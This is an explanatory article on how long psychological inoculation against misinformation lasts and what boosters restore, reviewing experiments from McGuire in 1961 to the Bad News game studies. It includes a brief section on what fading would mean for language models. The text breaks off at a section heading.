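# How long psychological inoculation lasts and what boosters restore, in people and in language models

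## What psychological inoculation is and what it means for its effect to fade

Psychological inoculation prepares people to resist manipulation before they meet it. A communicator warns them that misleading messages are on the way, shows them a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it. The name comes from vaccination, in which a weakened virus prompts the body to build defences against the real one. William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first experiment on it in 1961, and researchers have since applied it to smoking, election campaigns, conspiracy theories and climate science.

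A person who learns why a claim is misleading may not see that claim until a month later, when the lesson may have worn off. Psychologists have tried to measure this loss for about sixty years. More recently, researchers have begun to study a related question in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can also be persuaded by bad arguments.

### A petition and its refutation

About 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. But the organisers of the Oregon Global Warming Petition Project claim on their website that more than 31,000 American scientists have signed a petition. According to its text, there is no scientific evidence that human carbon dioxide emissions will cause catastrophic heating in the foreseeable future. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate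 Change*, asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about six common arguments against the scientific consensus. The argument behind the petition, that scientists do not agree, was the most familiar and the most persuasive, and the researchers then tried to prepare people for it.

A reader in their experiment first sees a warning that "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics" to make the public think scientists disagree. This is the forewarning. Next she learns that some of the petition's signatures are fraudulent, including those of Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1 percent of the signatories have a background in climate or atmospheric science. This is the refutation in advance, also known as prebunking. It weakens the claim in the sense that she encounters the claim together with its rebuttal. She then sees the petition itself,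 with no commentary, which inoculation researchers call the attack.

In McGuire's theory, the warning motivates the reader to defend her belief by making her feel that it is open to challenge. The refutation gives her arguments for defending it.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,167 participants to six groups. Before and after reading, each participant estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change.

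| What the group read | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on climate (a word puzzle) | 72.2 | 72.5 | +0.4 |
| The 97 percent figure | 70.6 | 90.3 | +19.7 |
| The petition | 72.0 | 63.1 | −9.0 |
| The 97 percent figure, then the petition | 73.5 | 73.0 | −0.5 |
| The 97 percent figure, a warning with a short general refutation, then the petition | 73.3 | 79.8 | +6.5 |
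| The 97 percent figure, a warning with a detailed refutation, then the petition | 71.2 | 83.9 | +12.7 |

The petition alone lowered people's estimates by nine points. When people read it after the 97 percent figure, it cancelled the whole increase that the figure had produced. Readers who had the detailed inoculation kept about two-thirds of that increase, and readers who had the general one kept about a third.

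Every inoculated reader had also seen the 97 percent figure, so the fair comparison is with the group that saw the figure and then the petition. Compared with that group, the detailed inoculation added about 13 points and the general one about 7. The general refutation also says that scientists agree, so some of its 7 points may come from reading that message twice.

Because all of this happened in one sitting, van der Linden and colleagues acknowledged that they could not assess how fast the protection decays. Measuring that requires a delay between the inoculation and the petition. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) later used such delays, of up to a month, in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*.

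### The forms an inoculation can take

The lesson about Darwin and the Spice Girls is issue-based, meaning that it refutes one particular claim. A technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation on any topic. For the petition, it would teach the "fake experts" trick, which uses many people who look qualified to make it seem that scientists disagree. A reader who understood this trick could also recognise it in the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, another document against the climate consensus. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it.

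Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, showed that people can learn about a misleading tactic from one topic and resist it in another. Their first experiment used a mock news article that gave climate scientists and contrarians equal space. Readers who saw only this article estimated scientific agreement on climate change at 63.5 percent, compared with 68.9 percent in a control group that didn't see it. Another group first read how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public about scientific agreement, and their estimate after reading the same climate article was 70.0 percent.

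Fransen, Mollen and colleagues dispute that the two forms are the same treatment. In *Sixty Years Later*, a replication of the 1961 experiment, they argue that an issue-based inoculation gets people to think of arguments for their own position, which strengthens the belief itself. A lesson in techniques helps people notice that a message is manipulative, but they can notice this and still be persuaded. The strengthened belief and the skill at spotting manipulation may therefore fade at different speeds.

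Inoculations also differ in how actively people take part. In passive inoculation people read or watch material, while in active inoculation they produce some of it themselves. McGuire and Papageorgis already had some participants write and others read. The best-known modern active version is *Bad News*, an online game in which players act as a fake-news producer on a simulated social network and try out six common misinformation techniques. The game is technique-based, whereas the petition text is passive and issue-based. Short videos that explain emotionally manipulative language are passive and technique-based.

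### How researchers measure resistance

Inoculated people's belief usually still weakens somewhat after they read arguments against it. Fransen and colleagues tested inoculation on 679 Dutch students, using two beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education matters. Between two and seven days after the inoculation, the students read a strong essay against each belief. On a 15-point scale, average belief fell by 1.40 points in the inoculated group and by 2.22 points in the control group, which had no preparation. The protective effect is the difference, 0.82 points. Students who had read only arguments in favour of the beliefs did no better than the control group, as their belief fell by 2.40 points.

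The average also combines uneven results across topics. Inoculated students lost 1.30 points less than the control group on education but only 0.34 points less on antibiotics, and the 0.34-point difference could be due to chance.

A gap of 0.82 points on a 15-point scale is hard to set beside a gap of 13 percentage points in estimates of scientific agreement. Psychologists therefore convert such gaps into an effect size called *d*:

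*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average, and the usual formula for *d* pools it across the two groups. In the Dutch experiment, the losses had standard deviations of 1.72 and 2.24 points, which pool to about 2. Dividing 0.82 by that gives a *d* of about 0.41 standard deviations.

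By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these labels are arbitrary, and that a programme which reliably cut suicides with a *d* of only 0.1 would matter a great deal. He also describes a more intuitive measure, the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group. That chance is 50 percent when there is no effect and about 64 percent when *d* is 0.5, provided that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Effects of the size usual in this field improve the odds across a population but leave many individuals unprotected.

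*d* can mislead because it depends on the spread in its denominator. van der Linden and colleagues report a *d* of 0.75 for the detailed inoculation, measured against the group that did the word puzzle. That group's estimates barely moved, so the spread of its changes was very small, which made *d* large. Measured against the fairer comparison group, which saw the 97 percent figure and then the petition, the gap is slightly wider in percentage points, but *d* is only about 0.55. Values of *d* can be compared only if they come from comparable groups. Some authors also report a *d* for the change within a single group from before to after, which can't be used as a measure of the difference between groups.

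Technique-based inoculations need a different kind of post-test because they don't protect a single belief. Participants typically rate social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral. Someone who has merely become suspicious of everything will rate the manipulative posts poorly and look well protected. Researchers therefore prefer to score discernment, which is how well someone tells the manipulative posts from the neutral ones. General suspicion lowers the ratings of both kinds and leaves discernment unchanged. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) separated discernment from general suspicion in data from 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general.

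Rating posts on request is still an artificial task. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note that there is much evidence that people recognise a technique when a researcher asks about it, but it is much less clear whether they spot it unprompted while scrolling. An estimate of how long protection lasts therefore applies to the task used to measure it.

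### Decay, retention and boosters

Decay here means a fall in the protective effect over time, whatever the cause. Maertens and colleagues use the word in the same way, without claiming that forgetting explains it. The protective effect is the difference between the inoculated group and a comparison group, so measuring its decay requires scores from both.

Measuring how much the effect has faded requires comparing inoculated readers with unprepared readers at each date. Suppose that on the day of the lesson, inoculated readers who see the petition estimate scientific agreement at 84 percent and unprepared readers estimate it at 73, a gap of 11 points. A month later, inoculated readers who see the petition answer 79, five points lower. If unprepared readers now answer 68, perhaps after a month of hostile news about climate scientists, the gap is still 11 points and the effect has not faded.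 If unprepared readers instead answer 79, perhaps because journalists have since exposed the petition, the gap is zero and the effect has gone.

This happens in real data too. *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements*, a follow-up of a language programme for young children, reports that the effect shrank from a *d* of 0.33 to 0.22, even though the children in the programme kept improving after it ended. The control children improved faster, possibly because their schools had learned of their difficulties and given them extra help.

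Retention is the share of the initial effect that remains at a later test. For the language programme it is 0.22 divided by 0.33, or two-thirds. Retention is useful for comparing inoculations with different initial effects, but it should be reported with the initial effect, because even a tiny effect can be fully retained. It is also a ratio of two estimates, each with its own error, so in small studies it can vary widely and even exceed 100 percent.

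Besides the protective effect, memory of the message and motivation to resist can fade, and researchers measure them separately. To test memory of the petition text, Maertens and colleagues wrote 12 questions, including whether the earlier messages had dealt with false petitions and what their topic had been. For motivation, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as that thinking about climate misinformation motivates them to resist it.

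Memory, motivation and protection don't always fade together. One reader may remember the detail about the Spice Girls but no longer care enough to object when a friend shares the petition. Another may want to object but have forgotten the counterarguments. A third may have forgotten everything except the conclusion that scientists agree, and still not be persuaded by the petition. A fall in memory scores therefore doesn't prove that protection has fallen.

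A booster is a later, usually shorter exposure meant to maintain or restore protection. It can repeat the original message, give people new practice with the same techniques, or renew only the warning. To test whether a booster added anything, researchers must compare boosted people with people who had only the first dose. They must also compare boosted people with people who had no inoculation, to see whether any protection exists, though all of it could be left over from the first dose.

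### What "over time" means for a language model

A language model produces text using its weights, billions of numbers that developers set during training. The weights normally stay fixed when people use the model, so a conversation doesn't change them. The context, which is the text the model receives when it answers, does change. It includes the developer's instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. It grows with each message, and a new conversation starts with a fresh context. Some chatbots appear to remember their users between conversations, usually because the software saves notes and adds them to the new context.

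A developer could put an inoculation in a model's context or in its weights. To put it in the context, the developer could write the warning and the refutation of the petition into the model's instructions. To put it in the weights, the developer could fine-tune the model, which means training an already trained model further, on many examples of misleading petitions and sound replies. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, its effects carry over into every later conversation.

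A person may forget an inoculation in the month before an attack, but the passage of time alone does not change a model with fixed weights. For a model, fading "over time" can mean fading over a long conversation or over successive rounds of fine-tuning. In a conversation, the attack may come in the second message or in the fortieth, after a long stretch of pressure. The refutation may still be in the context word for word by then, so forgetting in the human sense is a poor explanation if the model gives way. With fine-tuning, later training for an unrelated purpose may weaken the resistance that earlier training built. Both kinds of fading should be measured against a comparison model that was not inoculated. To test fading over a conversation, the comparison model goes through the same long conversation without the inoculation. To test fading over fine-tuning, it goes through the same later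 training without the earlier training that built resistance.

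## 1961 to 2018: the first persistence experiments, the first boosters and the two-week estimate

The earliest evidence on how long inoculation lasts comes from experiments that William McGuire ran on university students around 1960. A vaccine matters most to a body that has never met the virus, so McGuire looked for beliefs that were firmly held and had never been challenged. He called them cultural truisms and found them among common beliefs about health. Students agreed that people should brush their teeth after every meal, that mental illness is not contagious, that penicillin had been of great benefit to mankind and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early. According to *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a master's thesis that reviews McGuire's experiments, more than 75 percent of the students tested marked the top of a 15-point scale of agreement.

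### Attacking what everyone believes

In the experiment McGuire (1961) reported in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, 168 students thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking for selecting government officials. They had five minutes to read each 600-word message and underline the most important clause in every paragraph. The underlining made them read closely and disguised the experiment's purpose.

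One of the beliefs was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. One refutation message raised and then answered the objections that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. Another version did the same with the objections that check-ups would encourage hypochondria and that people with symptoms would put off seeing a doctor until their next appointment. A support message gave only reasons in favour of check-ups, such as catching illnesses early. The attack developed one of these pairs of objections at length, with supposedly factual evidence.

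Because he had two pairs of objections, McGuire could attack students' beliefs with arguments they had already seen refuted or with arguments that were new to them. A student could resist a refuted argument by remembering the answer, but to resist a new one, the student must have got the answer, or the will to resist, from somewhere else. McGuire expected these two kinds of protection to change differently over time.

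In the first inoculation experiment, McGuire and Papageorgis left two days between the preparation and the attack. According to the averages Vinson gives, the attack cut belief among unprepared students from 12.62, which is firm agreement, to 6.64, slightly below the middle of the scale. Students who had worked through a refutation ended at about 10.3, so the preparation prevented about 3.7 points of the drop, or roughly 60 percent. Students who had received only arguments supporting the belief ended at 7.39, which was not significantly better than no preparation.

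Yet before any attack, support had strengthened the beliefs more than refutation had, to about 14.3 compared with 13.9. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. How convinced people are just after a message is a poor guide to how well their beliefs will resist an attack two days later.

Students who read a finished refutation also did better than those who had to write one, with beliefs averaging about 11.3 after the attack, compared with about 9.3. McGuire and Papageorgis had predicted this because they expected people with no practice in defending a truism to have little to write.

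### Why McGuire expected a delay to help

McGuire found a puzzle when he compared experiments with different delays. The 168 students faced the attack in the same two-hour session as the preparation. They were almost fully protected against arguments they had just seen refuted, with belief averaging 12.16, compared with 12.44 among students who read no messages on the topic. A refutation on its own did not protect them against new arguments, as belief fell to 9.96, about the same as the 9.94 without preparation.

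In another of the 1961 experiments, the attack came a week after the refutation. Vinson reports that belief fell to 5.73 among students who received only the attack, but stayed at 8.70 among those who had first read a refutation of arguments not used in the attack. This protection of nearly three points did not differ significantly from that of students whose refutation had matched the attack.

McGuire explained this by separating the motivation to defend a belief from the material to defend it. A refutation provides both, even without an explicit warning. The reader can use its answers immediately against an attack that repeats the refuted objections, but they are of little use against other objections. For those, the reader has a new sense of vulnerability but needs time to gather material. A student who learns on Monday that people object to yearly check-ups may spend the next few days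 noticing reasons to have them, recalling a relative whose illness a doctor caught early, or asking a friend in medical school. By Wednesday she has her own defence, some of which will work against objections she has never heard.

Two other results fit this account. In the session with no delay, McGuire gave some students a support message along with the refutation, so they received ready-made material when they had a reason to want it. After an attack with new arguments, their belief averaged 11.25, about 1.3 points above that of unprepared students. Refutation alone had added almost nothing, and support alone had added only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. McGuire and Papageorgis also reported in 1962 that warning students of an attack raised their average final belief from 10.93 to 11.67. The whole gain came from students who had received support, the only kind of preparation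 that contained no threat of its own.

McGuire used this reasoning to predict how three kinds of protection would change over time. Protection from a support message should vanish quickly, because unmotivated readers do not retain what they read. Protection against refuted arguments should decline more slowly, as people forget the answers but stay motivated for a while. Protection against new arguments should rise at first, while people gather material, then fall once they begin to forget it.

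McGuire tested all three in 1962 by attacking students' beliefs immediately, after two days or after seven days. The small protection from support was gone within two days. Students attacked with arguments they had already seen refuted averaged 11.08 after two days, 0.26 points lower than at the start, a difference that could be due to chance. By the seventh day, their scores were significantly lower. Students attacked with new arguments resisted better after two days than immediately. The results confirmed that protection from refutation outlasts protection from support, and that protection against new arguments grows at first.

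The delays had to be compared within one experiment because the strength of the attack had varied widely across the earlier ones. Among students with no preparation, for whom the delay can't have mattered, the attack lowered belief by 2.5 points in the single-session experiment, 6.0 in the two-day one and 7.5 in the one-week one. A stronger attack leaves more room for a protective effect to appear, which could partly explain why protection seemed to grow between the single-session and one-week experiments.

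### How well the delay hypothesis held up

The 1962 result established that protection against new arguments can grow over two days, but McGuire had only weak direct evidence that people spend those days collecting arguments. In the one-week experiment, students listed arguments against the attack. Those who had read a refutation listed somewhat more than the unprepared students, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p < .20). High-school teachers then rated the quality of the arguments on a five-point scale, giving the two groups 3.19 and 3.01. Vinson doubted the ratings altogether because the teachers had no training in judging arguments.

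The same experiment found a clearer difference in how credible students found the attack. On a scale that ran up to 70, unprepared students gave it about 54 points and both refutation groups gave it about 46. So a refutation may protect partly by making the whole line of attack look less credible, including the parts the refutation never mentions. Students wouldn't need to gather arguments for this to work, but it doesn't explain why protection would be greater on the third day than on the first.

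Pryor and Steinfatt repeated McGuire's method in 1978 with beliefs of three strengths, attacking them either immediately or seven days after the preparation. For strongly held beliefs, every kind of preparation, including support, protected students completely, so McGuire's contrast between support and refutation disappeared. For beliefs near the middle of the scale, refuting the same arguments used in the attack protected people at both times. Refuting other arguments protected them immediately but not after a week, the reverse of what McGuire's one-week experiment had suggested.

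Pryor argued that the truisms were no longer truisms because students had by then heard arguments on both sides. The students were therefore already motivated, and support messages had become useful to them. Vinson's pretest on toothbrushing is consistent with this explanation, since students marked the top of the scale on only 20 of 80 completed scales, or 25 percent. When Fransen and colleagues piloted McGuire's original beliefs with Dutch students about four decades later, none of the beliefs reached an average of 13 out of 15.

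This limits what we can infer from the 1962 curves about misinformation today. McGuire's delay gave people time to build a defence they had lacked. Someone who has argued about vaccines or climate change for years already has one, so during a week's delay she may only forget. His longest delay was also seven days, which is short compared with an election campaign or a school year.

### Campaigns and cigarettes

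From the late 1980s, the communication researcher Michael Pfau and various colleagues tested inoculation outside the laboratory. They tried it against attacks on political candidates, advertisements that disparage a competitor's product, and the pressure on teenagers to smoke. People disagree about these matters from the start. The gaps between inoculation and attack also grew from days to weeks and then months.

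Ivanov, Pfau and Parker (2009), in *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?*, reviewed this work and divided the effects of time into delay, the time people need to produce counterarguments, and decay, the later loss of protection. They counted a 1990 study by Pfau's group among those that had found decay, alongside McGuire's and Pryor and Steinfatt's. They pointed to motivation as a likely cause. Chester Insko had argued in 1967 that the urge to gather supporting material would fade along "the ordinary forgetting curve". On that view, protection would decay even if people remembered the message perfectly. McGuire and others later examined whether lasting opinion change depends on recall at all.

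Fransen and colleagues point out that many of the field studies, including a 1988 study by Pfau and Michael Burgoon, measured attitudes only after the attack, a weakness the truism experiments largely avoided. If inoculated voters then think better of their candidate than other voters do, the message may have made them resistant, or it may have raised their opinion of the candidate immediately, leaving them as easy to sway as everyone else. If that difference shrinks when the attack comes longer after the message, the cause could be fading resistance or the ordinary fading of a persuasive message.

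The longest follow-up of the period was in a study of smoking. Pfau, Van Bockern and Kang (1992), in *Use of inoculation to promote resistance to smoking initiation among adolescents*, showed inoculation videos to 1,047 young adolescents in a city in the American Midwest, with reinforcement videos eight or nine weeks later. They tested the pupils in February, nearly 19 weeks after the inoculation, and again in May, at about 33 weeks. They did not stage a persuasive attack, but relied on the persuasion pupils met from friends, older siblings and advertisers. This made the test realistic, but the amount of persuasion varied from child to child.

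The videos worked only among adolescents with low self-esteem. In that group, inoculated pupils had less favourable attitudes to smoking, were more likely to resist it openly and were less likely to take it up. Pfau and colleagues noted that these pupils were already the most at risk, which makes the result practically important. However, effects found in only one part of a sample often fail to replicate.

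In *The Persistence of Inoculation in Conferring Resistance to Smoking Initiation Among Adolescents*, Pfau and Van Bockern (1994) followed the pupils from the first report into their second school year. Inoculation now showed an effect on attitudes across the whole group, which they described as "modest persistence". The special benefit for pupils with low self-esteem was weak in the autumn, about a year after the videos, and had gone by the spring. If real, an effect of a short video on attitudes more than a year later is remarkable. But the effect had appeared in only one subgroup in the first year, so it is hard to treat the general effect in the second year as what remained of it.

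Pfau and Van Bockern also observed that attitudes against smoking deteriorate quickly after children move from primary to secondary school. They concluded that inoculation has to come at that transition. Later, many pupils no longer hold the belief that the message is meant to protect. This limits durability independently of memory, because learning to defend an opinion is of little use to someone who has since dropped it.

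### The first boosters

If protection fades, the vaccine comparison suggests a second dose. McGuire had already tried what he called double defences, one of which paired refutation with support. In another, students both wrote and read refutations, which helped them more against attacks that repeated the refuted arguments than against attacks that used new ones. In the refutation-and-support experiment, though, students received the two messages minutes apart in the same session, so it tested a larger first dose and could not show whether a later message restores protection that has begun to fade.

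Later attempts were disappointing, and Ivanov and colleagues called the literature on boosters "equivocal". In 1966, Tannenbaum, Macaulay and Norris found that boosters increased resistance, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Ivanov and colleagues also listed the second-year smoking study among several in which boosters had only limited success. Pfau's group suggested bad timing as one possible explanation. Nobody knew when to give a booster, so researchers may have been giving it too early, while people were still well protected, or too late.

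In a study published in 2004, Pfau, Compton and colleagues followed 443 people through four phases over 54 days to compare two explanations of how inoculation works. One was McGuire's explanation, counterarguing, and the other was accessibility, which is how readily a person's own attitude comes to mind. Both contributed to resistance, largely separately but with some overlap. Ivanov and colleagues report that the study's boosters kept people counterarguing for longer but did not make them more resistant.

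Pfau, Compton and colleagues (2006) studied the timing of counterarguments in *The conundrum of the timing of counterarguing effects in resistance*, using two issues that divided Americans, restrictions on television violence and the legalisation of marijuana. Participants read an inoculation message, some received a reinforcement message 5 to 21 days later, and an attack followed at least 19 days after the inoculation. Each participant's counterarguing score was the number of counterarguments she identified multiplied by the average rating she gave them, so four arguments with an average rating of five scored 20.

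People produced counterarguments almost immediately after the inoculation, and this score then stayed stable for much longer than early research had suggested. McGuire's reasoning predicts that it should have climbed over the following days. The results fit another of his ideas better. Messages that refuted the arguments used in the later attack produced the most counterarguing at first, but their advantage wore off. More general messages, which did not address the content of the attack, were better at sustaining counterarguing. Reinforcement sustained it for up to 44 days.

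The 44 days refer to counterarguing and do not show how long protection lasted. Counterarguing means thinking of objections to a message, while resistance means holding the same attitude after the attack arrives. A person can list several good objections to legalising marijuana and still find the case for it more convincing. Another can stay unmoved without listing any, because her own view comes to mind so quickly that she never engages with the message. In the 2004 study, boosters increased counterarguing but did not change resistance.

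The 2006 experiment also measured resistance, through participants' attitudes to the attack message. All the inoculated groups, including those that received no reinforcement, were more resistant than the control group. So a single message still protected people at least 19 days later, without a booster. This finding received less attention than the 44 days, though it is more direct evidence of how long inoculation lasts.

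In their own experiment, Ivanov and colleagues tested whether repeated attacks, as well as time, wear protection down. They inoculated people who thought well of cars or television sets made in Japan or the United States, then exposed them to two rounds of competitors' advertising. An attack could weaken the defence, or it could act as a booster by showing that the threat is real and giving people practice in answering it. Among 433 participants, protection weakened somewhat after the second attack, but inoculated people remained better protected than those who had received support, a rebuttal only after the first attack, or nothing. It made no difference whether the second attack repeated the first or used new content.

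### Where the two weeks come from

By 2010, Banas and Rains had pooled 54 tests of inoculation in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Across all delays, inoculated people resisted persuasion better than people who had received supportive messages or nothing. They then sorted the tests by the time between inoculation and attack.

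| Time between inoculation and attack | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| 1 to 13 days | 0.42 |
| 14 days or more | 0.35 |

The effect is the same with no delay as with a delay of up to 13 days, so the rise McGuire predicted for the first days does not appear. This is limited evidence against him, because he predicted growth only for attacks with new arguments and a decline for attacks with refuted ones, and an average over both could easily be flat. The calculation also leaves out his own experiments because, as Fransen and colleagues explain, his papers reported too few statistics to include them.

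Banas and Rains described the last row of the table as a decay in resistance after two weeks, and other researchers came to treat this as a rule. *The Effectiveness of Attitude Inoculation Over Time*, a doctoral thesis at Auckland University of Technology, calls two weeks "the common point of decay" and criticises earlier work for rarely looking beyond it.

These figures do not support a two-week rule. The drop from 0.42 to 0.35 is small and would mean 83 percent retention after two weeks or more. It was also not statistically significant (p = .49). If delay made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The result does not show that protection lasts, either, because a comparison this uncertain can miss a real decline.

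Even a clear drop would not have shown that protection starts to decline at two weeks, because day 14 is only the boundary between two categories. If protection held steady for five weeks and then collapsed, the average for "14 days or more" would still fall, because that category mixes three-week tests with three-month ones. The table would then make the decline appear to start on day 14. A slow, steady decline from the first hour could produce much the same three numbers.

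A more basic difficulty is that the top and bottom rows of the table describe different people, who took part in different experiments run by different teams, with different messages and topics. A researcher who plans to wait two months before the attack may well prepare a longer message or choose a subject that participants care about, and she will lose the least interested participants during the wait. Each of these would raise the long-delay average and hide some of the decay. A tougher attack in the long-delay studies could raise or lower it. McGuire's attacks on very similar health beliefs did three times as much damage in one experiment as in another. When experiments can differ that much, a gap of 0.07 is very little evidence about the effect of time.

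To measure decay, a researcher has to hold everything else constant. She can randomly assign people from one pool to different delays, as McGuire did in 1962, or test the same people repeatedly, though a test can itself act as practice.

A speaker on the podcast *Opinion Science* uses the two-week figure for when protection peaks, rather than when it starts to fade. The speaker compares inoculation messages with medical vaccines, which need about two weeks to take full effect, and says inoculation research also finds that counterarguing takes about two weeks to reach a robust level and resistance takes as long to peak. Protection could peak at two weeks and then start to fade, but the meta-analysis found no rise before day 14, and the 2006 experiment found that counterarguing did not increase in the days after the message.

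The Auckland thesis does report a rise of this sort, but it is a marketing study that measured whether people intended to buy a product. A strong inoculation message worked best immediately and then lost its effect, until people who had seen it were worse off than people who had seen nothing. A weak message did little at first, peaked at around two weeks and then also became worse than no inoculation. Booster messages did not appear to help. An inoculation that ends up doing harm would be a serious matter, but intending to buy a product is very different from believing a false claim. The results also varied with age, gender, income and education, and when a sample is divided in so many ways, some striking patterns will appear by chance.

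### Two boosters, and groups of thirty

An experiment published in 2018 tested different delays and boosters together. It had 230 participants and five phases, and the attack came two, four or six weeks after the inoculation. Resistance weakened as the delay grew. This is better evidence of decay than the meta-analysis, because all the delays were tested in one study with the same topic and materials. The decline was gradual over those weeks, with no sign of a sudden drop at day 14.

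Some participants received the inoculation message again as a booster, once or twice. The researchers compared their attitudes after the attack with those of people who had received only the original inoculation. Higher scores mean people held their position more firmly.

| Comparison | With boosters | Without boosters | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One booster | 0.14 (31 people) | −0.17 (29 people) | 0.31 | .67 |
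| Two boosters | 0.71 (26 people) | −1.57 (32 people) | 2.28 | below .01 |

The standard deviations in each group lie between 2.6 and 3.0, so these differences convert to a *d* of about 0.11 for one booster and 0.86 for two. Someone reading the table quickly could conclude that one booster is useless and two are highly effective.

Groups of about 30 are too small to support that conclusion. For one booster, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so a single booster could help moderately, do nothing, or do some harm. For two boosters, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.4, so they probably help, but the benefit could be modest or very large.

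The averages are more informative than the p-values. People with two boosters scored only 0.57 points higher than people with one, while the two unboosted groups differed by 1.40 points. Most of the apparent advantage of two boosters therefore comes from the low scores of their comparison group. Those scores were most likely lower because the attack came later, when the original inoculation had worn off further. A booster can restore much more after protection has faded than while it is still largely intact, whether or not people have had an extra dose in between. This would also explain some of the earlier failures, which Pfau's group suspected were due to poor timing.

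The experiment also exposed inoculated participants to three attacks in succession, and their attitudes did not differ significantly from one attack to the next. Ivanov and colleagues, by contrast, had found weakening after an additional attack. However, this analysis included only about 30 people, too few to rule out a gradual loss. To separate the effect of the number of boosters from that of their timing, researchers would have to attack everyone on the same day and compare groups that had received no booster, one or two, with far more than 30 people in each.

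## 2020 to 2024: how repeated testing made protection look longer-lasting

In 2020 Rakoen Maertens, a psychologist then at Cambridge, and colleagues tested whether protection against the climate petition lasts. They gave people the 97 percent figure together with an inoculation, as in the 2017 experiment, but waited a week before showing them the petition. Part of the boost from the 97 percent figure faded over that week, but the effect of the inoculation held up. Maertens and colleagues later described this as no significant decay after one week.

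That result concerned a text about a single petition. The next experiments used a technique-based inoculation, which has to work on posts people have never seen.

### Three months or two

In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) had participants play either *Bad News*, the game about running a fake-news operation, or Tetris, as a control. Before and after playing, participants rated the reliability of short Twitter-style posts from 1 (very unreliable) to 7 (very reliable). Eighteen posts used one of the six techniques from *Bad News*. One claimed that the Bitcoin exchange rate was "being manipulated by a small group of rich bankers", an example of conspiratorial thinking. Three other posts were real news.

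The first experiment began with 151 people, and 118 completed all five rounds of ratings. The researchers had planned to stop after the third round but added two more, the last one three months after the game. In the second experiment, 194 people began and 110 finished. They rated posts before and right after playing, and then not again for two months.

The averages below come from *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020). The last column shows the protective effect, which is the drop in ratings of fake posts since the start among *Bad News* players minus the drop among Tetris players.

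| Round of ratings | Tetris | *Bad News* | Protective effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Before playing | 3.47 | 3.29 | |
| Right after | 3.39 | 2.68 | 0.53 |
| First follow-up | 3.37 | 2.62 | 0.57 |
| Second follow-up | 3.31 | 2.48 | 0.65 |
| Three months | 3.20 | 2.49 | 0.53 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Before playing | 3.41 | 3.14 | |
| Right after | 3.34 | 2.64 | 0.43 |
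| Two months | 3.32 | 2.90 | 0.15 |

In the first experiment, 100 percent of the effect remained after three months. In the second, about 35 percent remained after only two months, and it was no longer statistically significant. The obvious difference is that the first group had kept rating posts in the meantime.

The two experiments differed in more than testing, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one or the other. Nearly everyone in the second experiment who gave an age was between 18 and 24, while nearly half of the first sample was 30 or older. The second experiment also lost 43 percent of its participants, compared with 22 percent in the first. It began as part of another study and had no preregistered analysis plan. The contrast gave the researchers good reason to suspect that testing prolonged the protection, but it couldn't prove it.

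The three-month result is about suspicion of manipulative posts, and it is unclear whether discernment, the ability to tell real news from fake, lasted as long. *Bad News* players in the first experiment also lowered their ratings of real news from 5.71 to 5.30 right after the game, while Tetris players' ratings hardly changed. Subtracting the fake-post ratings from the real-news ratings gives a rough score for discernment, and on that score the immediate advantage of the *Bad News* players was only about 0.10 points. Maertens and colleagues considered three real posts too few for a reliable measure, and they pointed to a related study in which players came to trust real news more. That is a reasonable defence, but it leaves this experiment without a reliable measure of discernment.

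### Did people just remember their answers?

Participants in the first experiment rated the same 18 fake posts five times, so their resistance might have seemed to last only because they remembered their earlier answers. Or they might have worked out that "unreliable" was usually the safe choice, since fake posts outnumbered real ones by six to one.

Maertens and colleagues ran the third experiment to check. The 170 participants appear to be 100 new players of *Bad News* and 70 people from the first experiment who served as a comparison. The new players rated six fake posts and one real one before and right after the game. A week later they rated six fake posts they had never seen, this time mixed with six real ones. (The researchers added five of those real posts during the week itself, which was a change of plan.)

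If the protection had come from remembered answers, ratings of the new posts should have climbed back towards the 3.48 that the players gave before the game. If it had come from the lopsided mix, the even mix should have weakened it. Among the 87 new players who returned, the average rating of fake posts was 2.83 right after the game and 2.79 a week later. The 70 comparison participants, who had seen the second set of posts before, went from 2.85 to 2.63. Familiarity may have helped them a little, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

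So remembered answers and the ratio of fake to real posts do not explain the result, at least over one week. But all the new players had rated posts immediately after the game, so the experiment couldn't rule out that rating the first set had made them better at judging the second.

### Why a test can work as a lesson

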